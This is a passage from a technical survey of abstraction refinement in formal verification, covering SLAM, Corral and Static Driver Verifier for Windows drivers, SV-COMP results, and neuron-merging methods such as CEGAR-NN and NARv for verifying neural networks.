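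Interpolants make this separation possible because each belongs to a particular point on the path. Blast, a model checker from Berkeley, combines it with lazy abstraction. Blast builds a graph of reachable states as it explores the code, rather than building a complete Boolean program first, and labels each node with a formula over the predicates tracked there. When it meets a spurious path, it adds predicates along that path and rebuilds only the part of the graph they affect, leaving the rest as coarse as before. It never spends time on code it cannot reach. The Impact algorithm computes new interpolants for each path it examines instead of keeping a list of predicates.

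*Abstractions from proofs* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2004) used predicates from interpolants to apply Blast to C programs with more than 130,000 lines. The paper reports that this was not possible with methods whose abstractions kept more detail than necessary.

### How few facts the driver rules needed

In the first, much smaller experiments with SLAM, Ball and Rajamani used drivers of about a thousand lines each from Microsoft's development kit for Windows. They illustrate the method with a packet-processing loop from one of these drivers. Each pass through the loop acquires a lock and copies the packet count nPackets into nPacketsOld. If there is a request to process, the pass also releases the lock and adds one to nPackets. The loop repeats as long as the two counts differ, and the driver releases the lock once more after the loop ends.

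The first abstraction ignored the counts, so it allowed the driver to repeat the loop without releasing the lock. From this false alarm SLAM obtained the predicate nPackets = nPacketsOld. With this predicate added, the second Boolean program was sufficient for a proof. While exploring it, the model checker automatically found a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the end of every pass: either the driver holds the lock and the counts are equal, or the lock is free and the counts differ.

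Ball and Rajamani then checked whether three drivers used one lock correctly. Two passed with only the five predicates from the rule. The serial port driver needed one more, about the processor's interrupt level, because the code tested that level once before acquiring the lock and again before releasing it. The spinlock example has the same pattern. Each check took less than a minute on an 800 MHz PC.

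A second rule concerned requests that Windows passes to a driver. The driver must either finish a request at once or put it in a queue for later, and the status code that it stores with the request has to match the one that it returns. To check this, the tool had to follow the status code and a pointer to the request through the program. It started with 17 predicates from the rule and went through the loop four times on the serial-port driver:

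- After the first false alarm it added three predicates, about a local variable that held the status code for a while.
- After the second it added four, which followed the pointer into another function.
- After the third it added nine. In this case the driver had stored the pointer in a global structure and retrieved it two function calls later.
- The fourth round completed the proof, after Ball and Rajamani had corrected a copying mistake in the checks that they had inserted by hand.

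All four rounds together took about three minutes.

The SLAM team attributes the small numbers to the fact that driver rules depend mostly on control flow, which the Boolean program keeps in full from the start. The experiments fit this explanation, since the lock rule needed at most one additional predicate, while the rule about requests, which depends on where values go, needed 16. Four checks on small drivers are little evidence on their own, but SLAM2's later evaluation agrees with them, with a false-alarm rate below 4 percent across 5,727 checks on 69 drivers. A network's decision is closer to the rule about requests, since it depends on values at every step.

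### Loops that produce endless predicates

In the packet loop, one false alarm led to a predicate that was valid for any number of passes. Other loops produce a new predicate for each number of passes, and refinement never ends. Jhala and McMillan, in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (2006), give a short example:

```
x := i
y := j
while x is not 0, subtract 1 from x and from y
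if i = j, check that y = 0
```

The check always succeeds. If i and j are equal, x and y start out equal and stay equal, so when x reaches 0, y does too. The proof needs the predicates i = j, x = 0 and x = y, and the invariant "if i = j, then x = y".

A tool that derives predicates from one path at a time may never find x = y. Suppose the first spurious path makes no passes through the loop. That path is possible only if i = 0, and working backwards along it gives the predicates i = j, x = 0, y = 0, i = 0 and j = 0. These rule out the path with no passes, so the next spurious path has one pass and gives x = 1, y = 1, i = 1 and j = 1. The path after that has two passes and gives predicates with the number 2, and so on. Each refinement removes the current spurious path but brings the tool no closer to a proof.

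Interpolants can fail in the same way. For the path that runs the loop once, a solver can return x = i − 1 and y = j − 1 as the facts that hold after the loop. These are correct but apply only to that path.

Jhala and McMillan's remedy is to limit which formulas the solver can use. At first, the only number allowed is 0, so the solver cannot express x = i − 1 and has to rule out the impossible path with another formula, such as "if i = j, then x = y". That formula holds for any number of passes, and the proof succeeds. If the solver cannot rule out a path within the limit, the tool allows numbers up to 1, then up to 2, and so on.

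This procedure always finds enough predicates if a suitable proof exists. Any fixed limit allows only finitely many predicates, and each round either adds a new one or raises the limit. The limit therefore keeps rising until the tool finishes or the limit allows every predicate in the proof. The guarantee covers only proofs without quantifiers, in which no step can make a statement about all elements of an array at once.

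Jhala and McMillan tested the idea on 13 small C programs they had written, most of which fill, copy or join arrays and strings. Two tools that found predicates by working backwards from the failed check, SatAbs and Magic, verified none of them. Blast with ordinary interpolants verified eight, and on the other five the numbers in its predicates kept growing. With the restricted solver, Blast verified 12, each in under 30 seconds. The remaining program needed the number 200 in its invariant, and the tool ran out of time before the limit rose that high. The programs were written to require non-trivial invariants, so the results show that the remedy works on this kind of loop but not how often such loops occur in practice. On queries from two device drivers, the restricted solver was only slightly slower than an ordinary one.

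Arrays remained difficult for predicate abstraction. If one loop sets every element of an array to 0 and a second loop checks them, the proof must state that all elements up to position i are 0. Predicate abstraction cannot build that statement from predicates about single elements, and no list of such predicates covers arrays of every length. Jhala and McMillan (2007) also found that the shortcut of updating each bit separately, a weaker approximation, was good enough for drivers but failed on very simple programs when the property concerned data in arrays.

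### Predicate abstraction in today's verifiers

Verifiers for C now compete every year on a shared set of problems. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes SV-COMP 2026, which had 36,402 problems in C. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per problem. A tool gained two points for a correct proof and one for correctly finding a violation, but lost 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof.

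CPAchecker, which uses predicate abstraction with interpolants among other methods, came second overall. It solved 21,632 problems, while the winner, UAutomizer, solved 16,550. UAutomizer won because the scoring gives categories similar weight, and it did better in several of the smaller ones. UAutomizer also refines an abstraction in response to spurious counterexamples. This year's version of Symbiotic, which came third, added predicate abstraction.

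None of these tools relies on predicates alone. The competition's overview lists 24 common techniques, and CPAchecker uses most of them. It combines predicate abstraction with bounded model checking, symbolic execution and k-induction, which tries to prove a property by assuming it held for the last k steps. It also chooses among several strategies depending on the program.

CPAchecker ranked first in the category closest to this section's problems, where tools must determine whether a program can reach a forbidden function call. It solved 8,053 of 14,375 problems, or 56 percent, with two false alarms and no wrong proofs. Another 365 correct answers did not count because no separate checker confirmed their evidence. Two versions of an older tool, VeriAbs, scored higher, but the rules exclude tools without active support from the ranking.

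CPAchecker did less well on code from real software, a category that includes Linux device drivers, standard command-line tools and security firmware from Intel. It solved 1,857 of 4,394 problems, or 42 percent, and came third. Mopsa won with 1,920. It relies mainly on approximations its developers built in advance, rather than on predicates learned from false alarms.

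## When refinement stalled: false alarms, timeouts and a replacement engine

SLAM settled a much larger share of its driver checks than CPAchecker does of the competition's problems. Some SLAM runs still ended with neither a proof nor a bug, and Microsoft eventually replaced SLAM with another engine. Both engines ran inside Static Driver Verifier (SDV), the product that combines an engine with driver rules and a model of Windows. Because Microsoft's teams tested old and new engines on the same drivers, their results show fairly well which improvements came from the algorithm.

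### How the loop gets stuck

In principle, each refinement rules out at least the spurious path that prompted it. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* calls this the progress property. But there may always be another spurious path, as Jhala and McMillan's loop showed.

No choice of predicates can fix this for all programs, since the question of whether a program can reach an error is undecidable. The method for finding predicates still makes a difference, as Ball, Podelski and Rajamani, in *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking*, show with this program:

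```
x := 0
while x >= 0, add 1 to x
if y = 25 then
    if y is not 25 then
        z := -1
        while z is not 0, subtract 1 from z
        error
```

The error is unreachable, because y cannot both equal 25 and differ from it. A tool that collects predicates forwards from the start gets stuck at the first loop, where it finds x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 and so on, and never reaches the tests on y. A tool that works backwards from the error can get past the loop on z and reach those tests within a few rounds.

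Ball and colleagues also proved that their backward method finds a proof whenever an imaginary procedure with perfect guesses does. That procedure simplifies its description of the dangerous states by dropping conditions, and it always guesses correctly which ones to drop. The theorem sets no limit on how long the backward method takes, and it doesn't cover programs for which even perfect guesses produce no proof.

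SLAM could also get stuck when it already had all the predicates it needed. *Refining Approximations in Software Predicate Abstraction* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which a program assigns arbitrary values to x, y and z. The program reaches the error if x < y and y < z are true but x < z is false, which is impossible. SLAM already has all three comparisons as predicates, but it updates each predicate's bit separately. When the program assigns a value to z, the Boolean program can therefore make {y < z} true and {x < z} false even though {x < y} is true. The model checker reports this path, and SLAM determines that it is spurious. SLAM then looks for predicates that would rule the path out and finds the same three, so the next Boolean program is identical and produces the same false alarm.

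Keeping track of every connection between the bits would prevent this, but computing them all takes too long. SLAM therefore used a module called Constrain, which adds connections only when the loop is stuck. Constrain uses a theorem prover to check whether the C program could take each step of the spurious path. When it finds an impossible step, it adds a constraint that forbids that step in the Boolean program. It then drops from the constraint every predicate that isn't needed to show the step is impossible, much as IC3 shortens its clauses, so that the constraint also rules out similar steps. In the example, the resulting constraint is that if {x < y} is true, no step may make {y < z} true and {x < z} false.

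Other runs make progress but exhaust the available time or memory. From the outside, a user cannot tell whether such a run needs another week or would refine forever.

With a time limit, a run of the loop therefore has three possible outcomes:

- a proof that the program obeys the rule
- a violation, with a path that the C code can really follow
- a non-result, because the run exceeded its time or memory or found no new predicates.

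When a run ends in a non-result, the last counterexample it examined was spurious, so Ball and colleagues include non-results in the headline false-alarm rate in their SLAM2 paper. The rate also includes false defects, which are reported violations that turn out not to be bugs in the driver. SLAM can report false defects even though it tests every path, because the rule, the model of Windows or SLAM itself may contain a mistake.

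### What SLAM2 changed

SLAM2 shipped in September 2009 with the driver kit for Windows 7. It translated whole blocks of statements at once, which made its Boolean programs more precise.

SLAM1 followed a spurious path forwards until it met a contradiction, and took its predicates from that contradiction. SLAM2 can also work backwards from the error. Pointers could make the backward formulas very large, since an assignment through a pointer might change any of several variables. SLAM2 avoids this by using the forward pass to look up which variable the pointer referred to.

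Another change deals with lack of progress. A spurious path often contains several unrelated contradictions, and the first one may yield only predicates that are already on the list. In that case SLAM1 ran Constrain, and gave up if this didn't help. SLAM2 runs Constrain once and then searches backwards through the rest of the path for other contradictions, setting aside the conflicting conditions each time one yields nothing new. It gives up only after searching the whole path. In Microsoft's tests, this and the other changes got SLAM2 past the point where SLAM1 had given up in 28 checks. SLAM2 completed a proof in 15 and ran out of time or memory in the other 13.

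### From 25.7 percent to under 4 percent

The tests checked each of 69 drivers against each of 83 rules, for a total of 5,727 checks. The drivers were written for the Windows Driver Model (WDM), an interface that gives drivers access to low-level functions of the operating system. They had between about 1,000 and 30,000 lines of code, and some contained planted faults.

The rate of false alarms fell from 25.7 percent to under 4 percent. Each figure adds the percentage of all checks that gave no result to the percentage of reported defects that were false, so it is not a percentage of any single total. The new version of SDV also had better rules and a better model of Windows, so Microsoft's testers ran the old engine in it as well.

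| | SDV 1.6 with SLAM1 | SDV 2.0 with SLAM1 | SDV 2.0 with SLAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4,692 | 5,727 | 5,727 |
| Non-results | 285 (6%) | 123 (2.1%) | 187 (3.3%) |
| Reported defects | 157 | 564 | 512 |
| False defects | 31 (19.7%) | 51 (9.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |

Non-results and false defects together fell from 6.7 to 3.3 percent of all checks, a smaller gain than the headline improvement. Much of this gain came from better rules and a better model of Windows, which more than halved the rate of false defects with the engine unchanged (middle column). SLAM2 then removed nearly all the remaining false defects, but it produced more non-results than SLAM1 on the same checks.

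Much of that increase came from 64 checks that SLAM1 had passed but on which SLAM2 ran out of time or memory. Ball and colleagues did not investigate each case, but they had strong evidence that SLAM1 had passed these checks because it put too many constraints on its Boolean programs, which ruled out steps that the real driver could take. Such a Boolean program is no longer an over-approximation, so a proof about it may not hold for the driver. Ball and colleagues call this "false verification", "a real but little acknowledged problem with verification tools". Replacing an unfounded proof with a non-result makes the tool more reliable, even though the table looks worse.

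The team discovered the problem by comparing engines on the same checks. SLAM2 was also suspect because it passed two checks in which SLAM1 had found true defects. The team was still investigating these two cases when it published. Certificates like those the hardware competition now requires would catch such errors without a second engine.

In 2,477 of the 5,727 checks, a quick preliminary analysis showed that no chain of function calls led to the error state, so SDV never started the refinement loop. SLAM2's 187 non-results all came from the other 3,250 checks, so 5.8 percent of the checks that needed the loop ended without a result.

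Results were better still on drivers for the Kernel-Mode Driver Framework (KMDF), a newer interface that leaves less work to each driver. These drivers were much smaller. SLAM2 had two non-results in 5,202 checks, and none of the 271 defects it reported was false, so the combined rate was under 0.05 percent. SLAM1 had the same figures with the new rules, and the improvement over SDV 1.6 came mainly from the rules and the model of Windows.

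### How far SLAM reached

The SLAM retrospective gives running times for another test, which checked 100 drivers against 80 rules. The largest driver had about 30,000 lines, and all of them together had 450,000. The 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, an average of at most 108 seconds of processor time per check. SDV stopped any check that took longer than 20 minutes, and over 97 percent of checks ended in a proof or a reported bug. During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft applied SDV after all its other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

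*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* names three limits:

- SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, even with refinement.
- It could not prove properties that depend on invariants of data structures in the heap, for example that a linked list never leads back to itself.
- It handled only sequential programs. Other researchers extended it to concurrent ones, but only for a limited number of switches between threads.

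Only the limit on size carries over directly to a single pass through a neural network.

### Searching for a violation instead of a proof

In Windows 8.1, Microsoft replaced SLAM with Corral, an engine that looks for violations within a bound. In *Reachability Modulo Theories*, Lal and Qadeer give a theoretical reason for this choice. If a program can violate a rule, a tool can find the violation by trying longer and longer runs, provided it can decide whether each run is possible. No algorithm is guaranteed to find a proof for every correct program. Once the user limits how deeply procedures may call themselves, it becomes decidable whether the program can violate the rule within that limit. Corral treats loops as procedures that call themselves, so the limit applies to them too.

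The obvious way to do a bounded search is to copy the code of every procedure into the place that calls it and give the result to a solver. This can make the program exponentially longer. When Lal, Qadeer and Lahiri, in *A Solver for Reachability Modulo Theories*, tried it on drivers, it ran out of memory on the six largest programs. Corral therefore inserts procedures only when it needs them:

1. Block every call whose code is still missing. If the solver finds a violation, it is real.
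2. If there is none, let those calls return any value. If the solver still finds no violation, the program is correct.
3. Otherwise, the apparent violation passes through some of the missing calls. Insert the code of those procedures and return to the first step.

Lal and Qadeer illustrate this with a program that starts with i = 0, passes i to either foo or bar, and violates the rule if the result is at least 5. The procedure foo either returns its input or adds 1, calls itself with the sum, and passes what that call returns to bar. The procedure bar either returns its input or doubles it and calls itself with the result. The solver finds no violation with both calls blocked but an apparent one with both free, so Corral inserts the code of whichever procedure that path used. After more rounds, it can find a run in which foo adds 1 twice and bar doubles twice, giving 8. In this run, each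 procedure has three calls active at once. If the limit is two, the result never exceeds 2, and Corral reports that it found no violation within the limit.

The second and third steps are abstraction and refinement again. Letting a missing call return anything over-approximates the procedure, and a false alarm determines which code to add. Corral has a second refinement loop around this one. It starts by ignoring all global variables and adds back those it needs to rule out a spurious path, as Kurshan's localization does for circuits. This outer loop always ends because there are finitely many variables. In driver programs with between about 100 and 470 variables, Lal and colleagues found that most false alarms required adding only one or two. Microsoft's change of engine therefore removed learned predicates and Boolean programs but kept counterexample-guided refinement.

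Corral can still prove programs correct. If the second step finds no violation and Corral hasn't had to block any call because of the limit, the program is correct for runs of any length. In a test with 1,886 correct combinations of driver and rule, Corral proved 1,574, or 83 percent, this way. The share rose to 91 percent when Corral was also given simple facts about what each procedure does to the state of the rule, such as "if the lock was free before the call, it is held afterwards". The team generated candidate facts partly by reading rules and partly with heuristics from Yogi, another Microsoft engine. A separate procedure then kept only the candidates it could prove. The results support the earlier experience with SLAM that checking drivers usually takes few facts about data.

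The same test had 388 combinations with a bug. With a limit of 2, Corral missed nine that Yogi found. All nine involved one of two loops, which needed limits of 3 and 27.

### Where Corral's advantage came from

Lal and Qadeer (2014), in *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral*, write that the first combination of Corral and SDV was fast but reported too many false defects and missed too many real ones. They improved it and compared it with SLAM by checking 180 rules on 59 drivers that the SDV team had selected as some of the hardest. Of the 5,166 checks with a non-trivial running time, 1,033 involved a real defect.

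| | SLAM | First version of Corral in SDV | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed defects | 181 | 110 | 23 |
| False defects | 10 | at least 108 | 7 |
| Non-results | 430 | 203 | 209 |
| Speed compared with SLAM | 1 | about 2 | 1.8 |

The first version of the replacement engine was already faster than SLAM and ended without a result less than half as often, so these gains came mostly from the search method. Its false alarms came from the way it represented C programs, and most of its missed defects came from a low limit on loop iterations. Lal and Qadeer dealt with each problem separately.

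Representing memory involved a trade-off between non-results and false alarms. If a tool treats memory as one large array, any write might affect any later read, which led to 242 non-results on a smaller test set of 616 checks. Giving each type and each structure field its own array reduced these to 19, but then a write through an ordinary integer pointer can never change an integer field in the tool's model. C programs often change fields this way, so the tool reported violations that could not happen. The final version merges two arrays only when there is a reason to in the code, such as an expression that takes a field's address, and had 18 non-results on the same checks. On the 59 hard drivers, going back to separate arrays raised the number of false defects from 7 to at least 65.

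Integers posed a similar problem. Solvers work faster with ordinary whole numbers than with the 32-bit values a computer uses, but drivers often store several yes-or-no flags in the bits of one number. When the tool treated every number as 32 bits, it had 181 non-results on the smaller test set, compared with 18 when it did so only for values used in bitwise operations. When it didn't treat any bits exactly, it reported at least 67 false defects in the hard drivers.

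A limit of three passes was enough for most loops, but many drivers start with a loop that fills a table of 28 functions. The search cannot find a violation after that loop unless it completes all 28 passes. The final version estimates how many passes each loop needs and raises the limit for that loop alone. If a loop needs more than 50 passes, the tool approximates the rest. Without these two measures, it would have missed 109 defects instead of 23.

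The final version found 158 more true defects than SLAM, 88 of them because it dropped SLAM's assumption that no two pointers a driver receives from Windows refer to the same object. In one example, a driver gets an object representing a device, and a field of a related structure points back to that object. The driver deletes the device through this field. SDV's model of Windows never gave the field a value, so SLAM treated it as pointing elsewhere and missed the violation. Corral allowed both pointers to refer to the same object and found the violation.

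Allowing this can also cause false defects. In another driver, Corral reported that the code completed the same request twice, because it allowed for two fields pointing to one request. Experts on the SDV team knew that these fields always hold different requests. All seven of the final version's false defects were of this kind.

SLAM had timed out on another 65 of the 158 defects, and Lal and Qadeer did not investigate the last five. At most 70 defects, or 44 percent, can therefore count as evidence that Corral's search was better. The true number is probably lower, because ten of the timeouts involved long loops that Corral handled by approximation, and Lal and Qadeer think the same technique could have helped SLAM. The other 88 defects reveal a weakness in SLAM's model, which excluded the violations. Refinement could not have corrected this, because it only adds detail from the program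 and that model.

Yogi stayed in the product as a backup, and SDV ran it whenever Corral ended in a non-result.

### The end of Static Driver Verifier

Microsoft has since retired SDV and left it out of the driver kit for Windows 24H2. Its *SDV Deprecation Announcement* names CodeQL as the main tool for analysing driver code from then on. CodeQL treats code as a database that developers query for particular patterns or behaviours.

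In the announcement, Microsoft said the change was a better use of its resources because a dedicated team at GitHub already maintains CodeQL's engine. It also said that CodeQL works on a broader range of driver projects than SDV did and makes new checks easier to create. Microsoft asked developers which SDV rules have produced false positives, but it didn't give false alarms, timeouts or any other technical failure of SDV's engines as a reason for retiring the tool. It also plans to retire Code Analysis for Drivers, a separate tool, so the decision was part of a wider consolidation.

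The change affects what a clean result guarantees. A completed proof by SLAM or Corral covers every run of the driver, as long as the engine is correct and the model of Windows leaves nothing out. A bounded search that finds nothing covers only runs within the limit. According to Microsoft's *Interpreting Static Driver Verifier Results*, a completed rule meant only that SDV could not prove a violation, not that the driver was free of errors. When a CodeQL query finds nothing, no code matched the query, but the driver may still break the rule in a way the query's author did not capture.

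CodeQL cannot read SDV's rules directly. Microsoft said it planned to port more of them and acknowledged that CodeQL could not yet offer the same queries as SDV. Even so, the certification test for new Windows releases now requires only CodeQL results.

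## Neural networks: merging neurons and splitting them again

Abstraction refinement reached neural networks in 2010, while Microsoft was still using SLAM. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) verified a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis. The network has six inputs for the angles of the arm's joints, three hidden neurons, and one output. All 141 training examples had positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and Pulina and Tacchella checked whether the network could ever predict a position outside that range.

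The hidden neurons use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that is hard to reason about exactly, so the tool covers the curve with boxes. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the curve rises by at most p/4 over a step of width p, and a box of that height covers each step. If the solver finds a violation that the real network doesn't have, the tool divides p by 1.1 and tries again. This narrows every box, whichever input caused the false alarm, which is why Pulina and Tacchella call their method counterexample-triggered rather than counterexample-guided.

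The tool found inputs that took the prediction beyond ±0.55, and proved in about six seconds that it never goes beyond ±0.575. Even with three hidden neurons, greater precision took the solver much longer. For the easier range of ±0.65, it needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. A blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), notes that a program can guarantee such a range without any proof by cutting off values outside it.

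Pulina and Tacchella also used false alarms to improve the network. They added the first false alarm to the training data, together with the arm's true position, and trained a new network. The tool could prove a range of ±0.4 for this network. In ten attempts with a random example instead, the best range they could prove was between ±0.47 and ±0.6.

### Merging neurons without losing soundness

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) presents CEGAR-NN, a tool that merges neurons in a ReLU network and gives the smaller network to an existing verifier. The tool assumes a single output y and a property of the form y ≤ c. Adding a few neurons can convert most other properties to this form. The smaller network is an over-approximation if its output is at least as high as the original's on every input.

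To merge neurons safely, the tool must determine whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers y. In an ordinary network the same neuron can do both, through different connections. The tool therefore replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. Each copy keeps all the incoming connections but only some of the outgoing ones, which are divided among the copies so that y doesn't change. The tool works backwards from the output and divides the outgoing connections so that each copy affects y in only one direction and has outgoing weights of only one sign.

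Two neurons of the same kind in the same layer can then merge. If raising them raises y, the merged neuron gets the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection and the sum of their weights on each outgoing one. If raising them lowers y, it gets the smaller incoming weights instead. Taking the larger weights makes the merged neuron's value at least as high as either original value if its inputs are not negative, which is always true when they come from a ReLU layer.

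Here is a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1:

```
h1 = ReLU(2*x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + 3*x2)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Raising h₁ or h₂ raises y, so they can merge. The merged neuron's incoming weights are 2 (the larger of 2 and 1) and 3 (the larger of 1 and 3), and its outgoing weight is 1 + 1 = 2. The smaller network computes 2·ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂). Its maximum is 10, at the input (1, 1), where the original network also reaches its maximum, 3 + 4 = 7.

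The verifier can prove the property y ≤ 10 with one hidden neuron instead of two. For y ≤ 8, it can return (1, 1) as a violation. The tool then runs the original network on this input and gets 7, so the alarm was false. Undoing the merge restores the original network, which means the first call to the verifier was wasted.

With more neurons, the tool has to choose which one to separate, and it looks for one whose incoming weights and value on the false counterexample both differ a lot from the merged neuron's. In an example from the paper, three original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. The tool separates the first, whose value is furthest from 4. Removing one counterexample sometimes takes several splits. The loop always ends, at the latest when the tool has undone every merge, but by then the network can have four times as many hidden neurons as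 the original because of the copies.

### Results on collision-avoidance networks

Elboher and colleagues tested CEGAR-NN on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 310 neurons, 300 of them hidden, and copying raises the number of hidden neurons to as many as 1,200. They used Marabou as the underlying verifier, which is complete and works by splitting queries into cases and solving linear programs. One set of queries asked whether the networks always advise the aircraft to continue on its course when the other aircraft is far away. The other set concerned local robustness. Each query had a 20-hour time limit.

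| | Distant aircraft | Local robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved by CEGAR-NN with Marabou | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time, CEGAR-NN | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the final abstract network | 385 neurons | 104 neurons |

The median times cover only queries that both tools solved. CEGAR-NN was much faster on these, but solved 88 fewer robustness queries than Marabou alone. On the queries about distant aircraft, the final abstract networks were larger on average than the originals. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the abstract networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

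*CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that almost all of the 900 robustness queries have a real violation. To settle such a query, the abstract network only has to lead the verifier to an input on which the original network also fails. The small size of the abstract networks on these queries is therefore not evidence that a proof could also leave out two-thirds of a network.

Zhao and colleagues also found errors when they repeated the tests on distant aircraft. In 28 of the 90 queries, Marabou reported that an abstract network had no violation when it had one. Some of the developers of Marabou and CEGAR-NN confirmed the problem and said it arises in networks with both very small and very large weights. Merging probably makes such networks more common, since it adds up outgoing weights. All 90 properties are true, so the final answers were right, but those 28 proofs were unfounded,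 as some of SLAM1's had been. Some of the 58 results in the table may have the same flaw.

Their own tool, also called CLEVEREST, tests for counterexamples before it calls the verifier on an abstract network. The test is a standard attack that changes the input step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. One round of testing took 0.26 seconds on average, while a call to the verifier took about 1,007 seconds. With a three-hour limit, CLEVEREST solved 62 of the 90 queries about distant aircraft, compared with 41 for CEGAR-NN without the faulty proofs. It needed the verifier only once per query on average, for the final proof. Testing a network therefore finds false alarms quickly, and nearly all the time goes into the proof. Zhao and colleagues don't expect the same of ordinary hardware and software, where testing has more trouble finding violations.

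### Using the range of each neuron

In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) improved the abstraction in their tool NARv, which needs at most two copies of each neuron instead of four. NARv can also simplify a network by freezing neurons, which means replacing them with their bounds. It first uses bound propagation to compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds for each neuron, layer by layer. It can then replace a neuron that raises y with its upper bound, or one that lowers y with its lower bound.

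In the small example, h₁ is always between 0 and 3. Freezing it at 3 gives 3 + ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂), which is at most 7. This proves y ≤ 8 with one hidden neuron, whereas merging caused a false alarm. Freezing h₂ as well leaves only the constant 7, which also proves the property.

Refinement requires more care in NARv because some simplification steps depend on others. Undoing them in the wrong order might produce a network that is no longer an over-approximation. NARv therefore keeps a graph of these dependencies and undoes a step only when no other step depends on it.

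On ACAS Xu, with a one-hour limit and the largest of four distances, NARv solved 886 of 900 robustness queries. CEGAR-NN solved 327 or 233, depending on how it chose its first abstraction. At the smallest distance, NARv and both versions of CEGAR-NN solved over 98 percent. NARv's final networks had between 210 and 271 hidden neurons on average, 10 to 30 percent fewer than the original 300, while CEGAR-NN's final networks had between 684 and 887.

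Liu and colleagues also tested two larger networks, one with 512 hidden neurons for handwritten digits and one with 600 for small colour photographs. Each query had a limit of ten hours:

- On the digits, at the largest distance, Marabou alone solved 7 of 25 queries and NARv with Marabou solved 20. At the smallest distance both solved all 25, but NARv took longer (100 seconds on average instead of 60).
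- On the photographs, Marabou alone solved 16 of 48 queries and NARv with Marabou solved 34. With Planet, another complete verifier, the number rose from 1 to 21.

The size of such gains depends a lot on the test. Liu and colleagues report that NARv was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than CEGAR-NN. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025) reports that a newer tool, ARVerifier, is 27 percent more efficient than NARv and 47 percent more efficient than CEGAR-NN. These figures imply that NARv was less than 1.5 times as fast as CEGAR-NN in the 2025 tests.

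Freezing has an advantage over merging for local robustness. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the small example can vary only between 0.9 and 1. The original output is then between 6.3 and 7, but the merged network's output is between 9 and 10. Even with both inputs fixed at 1, the merged network gives 10 instead of 7. By contrast, the range of h₁ shrinks with the range of the inputs, so the error from freezing it shrinks too. Robustness queries cover small regions around an input, where the error from merging can be much larger than the variation in the original output, and dividing the region into smaller pieces doesn't remove that error.

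*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) relies entirely on ranges. Its method, part of the verification toolbox CORA, finds neurons whose values all stay close to the same number throughout the input region. It removes these neurons and adds their combined effect to the next layer as an interval, which covers the error in both directions. It doesn't need to sort neurons by their effect on y, and it also works for sigmoid and tanh. Many sigmoid neurons stay close to 0 or 1 for a given image, and in convolutional networks neighbouring pixels often produce similar values. Ladner and Althoff report that the method can reduce a network to a fraction of its neurons with little loss of precision. However, a reduced network is generally valid only for one input region, so the tool usually has to build a new one for each query.

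*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) extends this work to convolutional networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merging to prove that certain input features determine a network's decision, no matter how the other features vary within a set distance. If the reduced network is too coarse for the proof, the method builds a more detailed one, merging only neurons that it had merged before. Without this restriction, the new network could merge different neurons and be less precise in some respects than the old one.

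### Changing the property along with the network

Since a merged network's output is too high, a verifier could compensate by raising the threshold in the property. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) does this in CEGARETTE, an extension of CEGAR-NN. In the small example with inputs between 0.9 and 1, the merged network's output is at least 9 and the original's is at most 7, so merging adds at least 2. A verifier can therefore prove y ≤ 8 for the original by proving y ≤ 10 for the merged network. The merged network's highest output is exactly 10, so the verifier can prove the property without undoing the merge.

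But the calculation used the fact that the original output is at most 7, which already proves y ≤ 8. The problem is general. Let l be the lower bound on the merged network's output, u the upper bound on the original's, and c the threshold. If l is greater than u, the method raises the threshold to c + l − u. The merged network's output is never below l, so it can stay within the new threshold only if l ≤ c + l − u, which means u ≤ c. In that case u alone proves the property, without any abstract network. If u is greater than c, every input in the region violates the abstract property both before and after the change, so raising the threshold removes no false alarms.

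Cohen and colleagues nevertheless report a large improvement. Across ACAS Xu and three handwritten-digit networks with 144 to 320 hidden neurons, CEGARETTE finished 2,674 queries and CEGAR-NN finished 1,618. As the paper describes the method, the higher threshold can explain new proofs only where bound propagation alone would have been enough, so the rest of the gain must have another cause. The paper's only baseline is CEGAR-NN, so it doesn't show how many queries bound propagation alone would finish. On ACAS Xu, the results depended heavily on the quality of the bounds. CEGARETTE finished 397 queries with the simplest kind, the same number as CEGAR-NN, and 851 with a better kind.

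### Proofs that a second program can check

The faulty proofs that Zhao and colleagues found are a reason to require certificates, as the hardware competition does. Marabou can already produce a proof that another program can check, but a proof about an abstract network doesn't by itself establish anything about the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a two-part certificate. One part proves that the abstract network has the property, and the other proves that it over-approximates the original.

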